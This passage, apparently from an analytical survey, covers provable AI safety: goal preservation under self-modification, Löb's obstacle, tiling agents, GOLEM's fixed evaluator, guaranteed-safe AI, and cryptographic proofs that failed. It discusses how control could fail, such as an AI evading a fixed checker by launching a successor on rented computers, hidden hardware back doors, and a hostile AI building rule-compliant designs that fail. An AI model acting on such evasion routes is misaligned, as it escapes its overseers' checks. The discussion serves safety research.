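| Chance of corruption at each change | Number of changes | Chance that the goals survive |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | A billion | About e^(−1000), or less than 10^(−434) |
| One in a billion | A billion | About 37% |
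| One in a trillion | A billion | About 99.9% |
| 0.5%, then half as much each time | Any number | At least 99% |

The phrase "sum to ~1" is a little loose. In the one-in-a-billion case, the billion chances add up to exactly 1, but the chance of at least one corruption is 63 per cent. In the last case, the chances of 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on add up to 1 per cent. The chance of at least one corruption is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the goals have at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving, however many changes there are.

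Risks might shrink like this if each version is better than the last at changing itself safely. They might also grow if later changes are larger and harder to check. Even a slow decline would help a lot. If the risk is 1 per cent at the first change, half a per cent at the second, a third of a per cent at the third and so on, the goals will eventually be lost, but they have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes.

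The risks may also not be independent. Suppose a method for checking changes has a 10 per cent chance of containing some basic flaw, and otherwise never fails. The goals then have at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving, whether the AI makes one change or a billion. Proof similarly concentrates the risk in the axioms, the specification and the hardware without removing it, and another method that did the same would work as well. The number of changes matters too, and nobody knows whether an AI would need ten or a billion. Ten changes with a one-in-a-thousand risk each would leave the goals with a 99 per cent chance of surviving.

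So Yudkowsky's argument rules out a constant risk repeated very many times, but not every imperfect method. In 2006 he asked only that the cumulative probability of failure stay low and bounded over many rounds of self-modification.

Sotala and a co-author preferred a 40 per cent chance of finding a method that is 40 per cent safe to a 10 per cent chance of finding one that is completely safe. On those numbers they were right, since the first option gives a 16 per cent chance of safety and the second gives 10 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that the 40 per cent safety figure was imaginary, because people who settle for a rough method never examine it closely enough to discover that "your doom probability is not 60% but ~1". That is true if the method carries a constant risk, which would accumulate over time, but somebody has to show that it does. Sotala and the co-author also pointed out that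 compromises and errors would make any real program depart from the theory, so a proof about the design might not apply to the program actually built.

Builders of self-improving software currently rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., ICLR 2026) discusses coding agents that edit their own code. The usual procedure builds a tree of modified versions and favours those that score well on software engineering benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. So a good score can mislead builders about the ability of an agent's descendants, even though ability is much easier to test than goals. The paper's title refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

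### Why an agent can't prove that its own proofs are trustworthy

An AI that demands proof before every change runs into a problem of its own. Suppose an AI called A acts only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. ("Safe" can stand for whatever property the designers have specified.) A is considering whether to switch on a successor, B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. It seems obvious that A should approve, but A needs a proof from T, and the natural proof is this:

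1. B will do only what T proves to be safe.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A can establish the first line by reading B's program. It wouldn't need the second line if it could predict each of B's actions and prove them safe one by one, but then B would be no cleverer than A and there would be little point in building it. Under what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, an agent must be able to trust a successor without knowing in advance what the successor will do. So A needs the second line as a general rule, which it has to prove from T.

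The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that makes this impossible. It says that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to T as a further axiom, and call the enlarged set T*.
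3. T* proves that T does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true.
4. If T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's result, T* must therefore be inconsistent.
6. Since adding "S is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves S.

Let S be "releasing the nerve gas is safe". If T could prove the general principle that A needs, it could prove that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove S. The same goes for every other action, so A would be willing to do anything. If T can also prove that some action is unsafe, then T is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

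Designers could give A the missing principle as an extra axiom. The result, T+1, is T together with "whatever T proves is true". An agent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T+1, for the same reason as before. If the designers start with ten layers, the first agent uses T+10, its successor uses T+9, and so on down to an agent that uses T, which can't approve a successor that uses any of these theories. Each version can prove less than the one that built it, although the purpose of self-improvement is to make later versions more capable.

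The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once they include sentences that refer to themselves. The paper constructs two logics that avoid this. They describe what an agent may know and believe, but someone would still have to turn them into a rule for approving successors.

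### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, with the same goals, which then approve similar successors of their own. They called these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions as infinite sequences of agents. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

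One way to do this, roughly, is to number the agents and give agent n the axiom "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then whatever agent n + 1 can prove is true". Agent n checks its own number, finds no such proof, and so trusts agent n + 1. But no agent can prove that all the later checks will succeed, which keeps the axioms from contradicting themselves. The construction shows that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out endless trust between successive agents, but it is highly artificial, since an agent's confidence in its successor has nothing obvious to do with whether set theory is consistent.

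The paper's abstract says that it only partly addresses the underlying puzzles. Its agents live in deterministic worlds, and the extension to probability is "very crude". A theorem stays proved whatever an agent learns later, but new evidence can make a probable claim improbable, so an approval based on probability may later look like a mistake. The paper also has no good rule for an agent with limited time to think. Such an agent can't search for the best possible successor, and a rule that accepts any adequate one is too weak.

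Yudkowsky admitted that all this was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but someone who can't describe even the unlimited player is confused about the game. A commenter doubted that this model was the right place to start. The commenter said one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it values positions after studying which adjustments won games. There were perhaps 10^10 such models, and the commenter saw no reason to expect work on any one of them to be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a theorem about an economy that builds another economy while preserving its basic prices, and that even a failed formalism helps people say exactly what is missing.

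The commenter's doubt is more serious now, because coding agents like those Wang and colleagues study do not choose their modifications by proving theorems about them. If no future AI does so either, the Löbian obstacle will never stop one from improving itself. It will still be an obstacle for anyone who wants to use such proofs to ensure that an AI keeps its goals.

### Trust without certainty

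People trust their future selves without proof that they will always reason correctly, so perhaps an AI could use probabilities to trust its future versions in the same way. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles.

Self-reference causes trouble for probabilities too. Take the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half", and suppose the system has exact access to its own probabilities. If it gives the sentence a probability below one half, the sentence is true, so it should give it a probability of 1. If it gives the sentence one half or more, the sentence is false, so it should give it 0. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues avoided this contradiction by letting the system be very slightly uncertain about its own probabilities, so that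 it can't determine whether the figure is just above or just below one half. They proved that a coherent system of this kind exists, but no computer could feasibly run it, and their theory covers beliefs without giving a rule for choosing successors.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *logical induction*, a method that a computer can in principle run to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats these probabilities as market prices and revises them as it calculates, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. In the long run, it learns to rely on its own later probabilities. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, and it may take impractically long to improve. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners by former MIRI researcher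 Abram Demski, reports a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. Demski hoped to improve the result significantly.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the paper, an agent trusts another version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. The agents follow "updateless" decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. An agent has less reason to modify its later self if that self will already act as the agent would have committed to act.

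Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, then act as the rewired robot would have. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

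Their most realistic theorem is about an agent that decides one situation at a time, and knows only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule. It needs much stronger assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one situation and can't force further self-modifications.
- The agent doesn't fall into certain traps of coordination with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button, and will receive $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now and miss the $10.
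- The agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. It might be indifferent, in which case the theorem doesn't rule out the change. The theorem also holds regardless of what the agent values, so an agent with a terrible goal would have just as little reason to change it. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that such theorems "have a long way to go" before they can yield significant practical advice.

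*Communication & Trust*, a 2025 follow-up, drops the assumption that self-modifications are a separate kind of action whose effects are certain. According to Demski's early 2026 *understanding trust project update*, the paper treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This is more realistic, since a robot that walks into a river may alter its program as drastically as one that edits its code. Demski has since moved towards a model closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page on the site of the research training programme MATS, describes one logical inductor that represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another that represents the progress of AI. The problem is to work out when one should trust the other. Nobody yet has a good answer, which would bear directly on whether people should hand decisions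 to a more capable machine.

### Goertzel's nagging parent

Goertzel's solution was to prevent the AI from modifying some of its own parts. When he described the problem to a Chinese friend in 2010, she said that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), he renamed the resulting design GOLEM, for "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture".

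A goal evaluator, separate from the AI, scores each possible future world. The AI has a searcher that looks for new programs and a predictor that estimates which future each program would lead to. A fixed "metaprogram" installs whichever program has the best expected score. The AI can also replace its searcher and predictor, and a fixed tester checks each candidate predictor against records of the past. The evaluator scores a future higher if this arrangement stays in place, so the AI has a reason to protect it.

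Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such an AI steadfast, assuming that the evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He had sketched some proofs, but he called the theorems "pretty weak" and did not publish them with the proposal. Even a strong theorem would guarantee little about how well the AI predicts. The tester judges a predictor by how well it would have done in the past, and a steadfast AI with a bad predictor may do great harm while pursuing the right goal.

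One critic, Mike Tintner, objected that a mind is not generally intelligent if it cannot radically change its goals, as people do when they convert from religion to atheism. Goertzel asked him to imagine a man whose only aim is to serve an alien god on a mountain. If the god tells him to do new science, make art and help cure suffering, he can be as creative as anyone. This seems a good answer, because someone with a fixed goal can still choose how to pursue it.

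The evaluator is a bigger difficulty because it has to score worlds that a far more intelligent system has thought of. Demski asked Goertzel whether a narrow, simple program could do this. If the evaluator is itself a self-improving AI, it needs its own evaluator, which Goertzel called the Chinese grandparent, and the series must end somewhere. After the exchange, Goertzel let the searcher learn faster programs that approximate the evaluator's scores. That makes the design more practical, but any errors in those approximations become errors in what the AI aims at.

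Goertzel came to think that preserving a formally defined goal is probably not that hard if the designers restrict self-modification somewhat. He expected it to be much harder to update the goal as the world changes while keeping its spirit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's tiling post noticed the same problem in a design with fixed code and a changeable database of beliefs, because the goal makes sense only in terms of the beliefs. For example, the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A machine built in 1970 with the fixed goal of curing mental disorders, as psychiatrists define them, would have changed its behaviour three years later without any change to its code. That change would have been for the better, since a machine whose definition was also fixed would have gone on doing harm.

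### No algorithm for every change

Later in the 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita claims a much more general limit. The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version. For a broad class of such rules, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to whether a program keeps this status, rather than to whether it is safe.

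Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that even when we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next change. An example in the same paper shows that this doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it gives an answer for every input, and suppose that each modification makes it stop answering every input except 0. The next change then makes any safe program unsafe, so if we know a program is safe now, we also know that it won't be safe afterward. The only undecidable question is whether the program was safe to begin with.

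The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose an AI's next version will be safe only if some calculation stored in its memory eventually finishes. A method that could predict this for every such AI would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists, even if all of the AIs are safe today. But designers can choose which changes to permit. If they prove that an autopilot is safe with any map of wind speeds, and let it modify only that map, it will stay safe while its behaviour continues to change. Gumbau Mezquita claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. That restriction would limit how much the system could improve itself.

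Gumbau Mezquita has a better argument against testing, based on a hypothetical series of systems. The version at stage t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and wrongly on every later input. If testers add one input at each stage, so that they test version t on inputs 0 to t, every version passes all its tests but is unsafe on the next input. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such a series is likely to arise by accident. A designer who reads the code would also spot the fault at once, although testers who look only at outputs can't.

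The paper also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do would have to be a general, self-modifying AI too, and would need its own supervisor. But a program that checks proofs line by line doesn't need general intelligence or the ability to modify itself, and it can check proofs that no human or simple program could have found.

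### Accepting only proved changes

An AI that accepts only changes with a proof of safety therefore avoids the undecidability result, as a cautious control procedure does, but it rejects some good changes and must wait for the checker to finish. Gumbau Mezquita objects that rechecking the system after each change does not, in general, guarantee correctness. But if the axioms are true and the checker is correct, anything proved about the new version is true.

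A problem remains if the new version will go on modifying itself, because a proof of its safety must then cover the changes it will accept later. Those changes will have been proved safe from T, so the AI must show that whatever T proves safe is actually safe, and it faces the Löbian obstacle again.

Designers can avoid this by keeping T and the checker fixed, as Goertzel did with his evaluator. People who believe T can then conclude that every accepted change is safe, without the AI having to prove that T is trustworthy. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* similarly suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. With T fixed, the AI could still become far better at finding proofs, but it could never adopt stronger axioms, even if it discovered some that people would accept.

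An AI that can rent computers could also bypass a fixed checker by writing a new program and running it on them, without editing its own code. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, points out that for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, its future self "is just another part of the environment". So is a successor on rented computers, which has its own code and no checker. The restriction therefore has to cover every action that might create a successor, and proving that it works requires reasoning about the physical world as well as about code.

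### Machinery that drifts towards its own needs

Remmelt Ellen, who had asked what people mean by "solvable in principle", thinks that no goal would keep such a system safe in the long run. Ellen and Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor, are concerned with machinery that learns and can maintain itself without any help from people. Since parts wear out, it would have to run its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Their argument has four main steps:

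1. As the machinery learns new code and makes new hardware, its parts vary.
2. Parts whose side effects happen to favour their own survival and copying become more common, whether or not anyone intends this.
3. The conditions that suit hardware mostly differ from those that suit people. Chip-making, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400 °C.
4. Over time, the machinery therefore changes the environment until people can no longer live in it. Landry estimated that this would take less than 500 years.

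The selection acts on the AI's parts and continues even if the AI's goals are excellent, which makes this different from the usual worry that an AI will seek resources as a means to its goals. Ellen doesn't think the AI could prevent this selection. To control its effects, an AI must detect them, predict where they lead, compare the result with its goals and make corrections. Its sensors pick up only a tiny fraction of what happens, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. Monitoring all the side effects of one piece of code also takes more code, which has its own side effects, so Ellen expects a larger AI to fall further behind.

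A commenter replied that an aligned and sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee this and avoid it, shutting itself down if necessary. Conditions on Earth would then depend on the AI's decisions rather than on selection among its parts. The commenter added that the AI could use enough error correction to keep its code essentially uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Ellen answered that this assumes the control in dispute.

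The commenter is right about copying. A common 256-bit checksum misses a random error about once in 10^77 times. A machine that made a billion copies a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in 10^51 of missing a single error. Living things evolve partly because they copy their genes imperfectly, and computers can remove that source of variation almost completely. But an AI that learns also introduces new code on purpose. A checksum can show that the machine copied the new code correctly, but not that the code is harmless, so Ellen's concern about learning remains.

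The drift would not necessarily be fatal. All control is incomplete, but it can still work. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without tracking a single molecule of air, and people can work safely next door to a furnace full of molten silicon. The argument succeeds only if harmful side effects build up faster than the AI can correct them, and Ellen's published account deliberately leaves out the formal reasoning that might show this. The argument also applies only to machinery that no longer needs people. An AI that depended on human miners and engineers would lose its supply of parts if it made the Earth uninhabitable.

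The human body gives some support to each side. Cells that multiply at the body's expense arise all the time, and the body suppresses nearly all of them for decades, yet cancer causes about one death in six. If an AI's corrections also fail at some small but constant rate, Ellen and Landry will eventually be right, because small risks accumulate. Yudkowsky feared a billion self-modifications for the same reason. How soon failure becomes likely depends on the rate. If the risk of failure is one in a million each year, the chance of avoiding it is 99.9 per cent over a thousand years, but only 37 per cent over a million.

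## What a safety proof about the physical world would need

A fixed checker can control what an AI does to its own code, but it has no hold over a successor that the AI starts on rented computers. To rule out that successor, or a poisoned reservoir, somebody has to prove something about the world outside the program. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most developed plan for doing so. The seventeen people behind it include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers who worry about losing control of AI. Besides the AI itself, their plan has three parts:

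- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change the world.
- A *safety specification* states which of those changes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

No output from the AI reaches the world until the verifier has approved it, so it doesn't matter how the AI was trained or whether anyone understands how it works.

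In the formal definition, the AI is a policy π, which takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and gives the probabilities of its next action. The world model m takes the state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It gives a set because people often don't know the probabilities. If engineers know only that tomorrow's wind will stay below 100 kilometres an hour, the model can allow every speed up to that limit without assigning probabilities to them. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt within a year. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

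The resulting guarantee is about the model m. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask, informally, that the model cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification, but their formal definition does not compare the model with the world.

They grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The lowest grade of world model is no model. Above that are simulators learned from data, then causal models audited by experts, and at the top are descriptions proved to agree with the laws of physics. The highest grade of specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want", and would have to settle every conflict between people's values. Other examples are much narrower, such as translating a program from one language to another without changing what it does.

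### From model to certificate

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann mentions a neural network that controls a power grid. A toy version shows how the parts fit together. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of current a second. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less. If the frequency moves too far from 50 hertz, equipment starts to disconnect. Let x be the frequency's difference from 50 hertz.

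1. *World model.* After each second, the new difference is x + u + w. Here u is the controller's correction, and w is a disturbance from changes in supply and demand. Engineers believe that w is never more than 0.1 hertz in either direction.
2. *Specification.* If the difference starts within 0.5 hertz, it stays within 0.5 hertz for ever.
3. *AI.* A neural network reads x and chooses u. Nobody knows how it decides.
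4. *Certificate.* The verifier shows that for every x between −0.5 and 0.5, the network's correction brings x + u to between −0.4 and 0.4. The disturbance can then add at most 0.1, so the next difference is also within 0.5. The same reasoning applies to every later second.

The verifier can cover every value of x by dividing the range into short intervals and bounding the network's output over each one. Checking a single step then covers all of the grid's future steps.

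Ammann's main example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down. If the controller always removes half of the difference and disturbances add at most 0.1 hertz per step, any difference above 0.2 hertz shrinks at the next step. A real grid has thousands of generators and lines, so nobody could write its certificate by hand. Ammann hopes that AI can find such certificates and that a small, trusted program can check them, which usually takes much less computation than finding them.

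The proof covers only disturbances of up to 0.1 hertz. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator held enough reserve to cover a loss of about 1,000 megawatts. Lightning struck a transmission line. Within a short time, a wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators cut out, and their combined loss far exceeded the reserve. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. A proof that assumed a loss of no more than 1,000 megawatts would still have been valid, but it would not have covered this event.

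### When the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this danger for a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the AI provably meets its specification in the model, then it should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The same formula applies to a billion risky self-modifications. The grid controller takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so a guarantee of 99 per cent for one year needs an ε of about one in three billion.

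Nobody can prove a figure like that by mathematics alone, because it describes how well the model fits the world. If engineers could only observe the grid, they would need about 300 years without a single wrong step to be 95 per cent confident of it. But they also know a good deal about why grids behave as they do, and a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, so the true risk may be much lower than the formula suggests. Even so, ε comes from measurement and judgement, so the guarantee is only as reliable as they are.

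Engineers who doubt the whole approach start from the fact that proofs work well for software because chip makers go to great lengths to make chips match their mathematical models. Nobody has done the same for people, viruses or the weather. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. This could show that the software was free of certain faults, but not that the parachute would open.

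How serious the objection is depends on what one wants to prove. A DNA synthesiser might come with a proof that it will not make certain known pathogens, since ordinary software can compare a sequence with a list. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the easy early targets, but the proof would not rule out a new virus that is on nobody's list. They also imagine an AI that can verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some limit. That is far beyond present biology, because it would take a model of what an unfamiliar sequence does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated one of the simplest living cells for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

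Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. The guarantee then doesn't overstate what is known, but it may be too weak to be useful. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous AI has to predict only one route to success and can correct mistakes along the way, while a proof has to cover every route.

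Their best answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and writing those beliefs down in a world model at least lets other people criticise them. That is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that the models will be accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything people might do, without predicting which they will do, and proving the system safe in every case. For example, a grid controller that copes with anything its customers switch on is better than one that depends on a forecast. But if the list includes an operator who disconnects every power station, no controller can be proved safe. Engineers therefore have to leave some behaviour out, and somebody may still behave that way.

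A model may also be accurate in the places an AI has already been but wrong about where it goes next. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because no forklift happened to appear on the robot's few visits. Delgrange wants the verifier to track how well the model fits each area and to leave the shortcut uncertified until the robot has more data. This is sensible in a warehouse, where someone can send the robot through slowly and watch it. It helps less with the actions that people most fear from a superintelligence, because nobody can safely test those.

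### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made a stronger claim in the subtitle of *Provably safe systems*, "the only path to controllable AGI". Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro has written about AI safety since the 2000s. Both later joined Dalrymple's group. Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to run a powerful program only if it carries a proof that it complies with safety rules. The computer scientist George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in 1998 for much simpler properties. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI would not start without a proof of safety.

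A proof is attractive because people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line program that can check any proof in standard mathematics. The check would be just as reliable if a hostile superintelligence had written the proof. They also write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible."

Their argument that no other path will work starts from Gödel's *completeness* theorem, which is distinct from his better-known incompleteness theorems. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then the axioms prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. It follows, on their argument, that any safe system has a proof of its safety. The plan's defenders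 also use this argument to answer people who doubt that the proofs exist.

For a finite computer that the axioms describe completely, the inference is correct, because one could in principle check every state, although the proof might be too long for anyone to write down. The inference fails for systems with no limit on their number of states. For example, the harmless bomb machine described earlier can't be proved safe from its own axioms. In that case, the completeness theorem provides only an imaginary structure that satisfies the axioms and in which the bomb goes off.

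A bigger gap lies between the axioms and the actual computer. Suppose an engineer assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it, and proves from this that no program can alter another program's data. In 2014, researchers showed that on many ordinary memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the values in the next row. An attacker could therefore alter the data even if every step of the engineer's proof were right. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe an attack in which a saboteur adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door that appears nowhere in the design.

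Something can also be safe without a proof. A new drug may be harmless even though nobody knows enough about the body to write axioms that would prove it. The completeness theorem is only about what follows from the axioms, not whether they describe the world, so neither a proof nor the lack of one settles whether an attack exists in the real world.

Tegmark and Omohundro partly accept this. One problem they leave for others is how to limit the errors that arise when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. But they also hold that only mathematical proof gives information that people can trust absolutely, because an adversary can forge any other evidence. Someone still has to inspect a chip to learn that it has no hidden capacitor, and an adversary might forge the results of that inspection. Proof can greatly reduce how much people have to inspect, but it can't remove the need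 for inspection.

Defenders of proof often point to bridges, which people cross every day without fear. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. An AI could supply a bridge design with a proof that it follows all the engineers' rules, and the client could check the proof without trusting the AI. This would be a real gain, but engineers wrote the rules for designers who want their bridges to stand. A powerful AI that wanted a bridge to fall would be very good at searching for a design that obeys every rule and falls anyway.

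### What "provably secure" has meant in practice

Cryptographers have been proving conditional claims about security for nearly fifty years, while other people try to break their systems. They have advantages that the builders of a Friendly AI would lack, because their systems are mostly digital and "nobody without the key can read the message" is far easier to make precise than "good for people".

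Breaking Rabin's 1979 encryption system is provably as hard as factoring a large number. The user publishes a number n and keeps secret the two primes that multiply to give n. To encrypt a message m, a sender divides m² by n and sends the remainder. Decrypting means finding a square root, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. As MIRI recounted in 2013, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, soon pointed out what happens if an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

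Suppose n is 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, divides by 77 to get a remainder of 23, and asks the user to decrypt 23. The possible answers are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the user can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the user returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. If the user returns 32, the attacker finds the other prime, 11, in the same way. The attack works half the time, and the attacker can try again if it fails.

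Rabin's proof rests on the same calculation. It shows how anyone with a means of decrypting can factor n, so an attacker who can get the user to decrypt messages can factor n the same way. The mathematics was right, but the formal definition of an attack did not include this case.

Sometimes the mathematics itself is wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a type of digital signature called OMS, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof-checking program would have rejected the faulty step if anyone had written the proof in a form the program could read.

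HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, went wrong in yet another way. By 2026 it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as big for the same security, and small keys had been one of HAWK's main attractions. The next day, HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

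The attack left the designers' proofs intact. *HAWK*, a set of slides on the scheme by Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, contains a proof that anyone who can forge a signature can also solve a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody had proved that this problem is hard. Recovering the secret key is another lattice problem. Roughly, the public key is a scrambled description of an ordinary square grid, and the secret key unscrambles it. Bos and colleagues relied on formal proofs for the soundness of the design, but for the size of the keys they relied on experiments and on attempted attacks that turned out not to be good enough.

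Claude's attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattices. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could mount an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in the lattices HAWK uses. *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a set of 2026 slides, reports that HAWK's proofs had become more rigorous over time, and that in May 2026 the US standards agency encouraged further study of the key-recovery problem for HAWK's particular kind of lattice. So experts knew where the weak point might be two months before the attack, and more rigorous proofs would not have strengthened it. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, describe a separate attack that would recover keys of any size in polynomial time, but only if four unproved assumptions about numbers hold.

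A design can also fail when its basic assumptions hold. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptography and found eight constructions that do not live up to their designers' claims. Each one fails "one level above the assumption it rests on". The underlying problem may be as hard to solve as everyone believes, but the designers made a mistake in building on it. One of the eight is an electronic voting protocol that was meant to let people who face threats hide how they voted, but does not.

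HAWK was only a candidate, so its designers could withdraw it before anyone depended on it. The builders of a superintelligence might find a false assumption just as quickly and still be unable to withdraw the system in time.

### When machines write the proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that their plan needed AI that could prove things about programs automatically, and that no such AI existed yet. The best result they could report came from a Meta system that in 2022 proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a large library called MetaMath. They correctly expected rapid progress. As of late 2026, AI systems write long proofs of new research results, which a computer then checks line by line. In December, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) covered a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two US encryption standards, though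 the standards remain secure. Anthropic published that work with machine-checked proofs.

This matters for safety because proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. The proof of the operating-system core seL4 took about 20 person-years. Ammann notes that components such as seL4 held up when a US military research programme had experts attack real systems that used them, including a helicopter that carries people. But the effort needed for such proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and AI may be able to change that.

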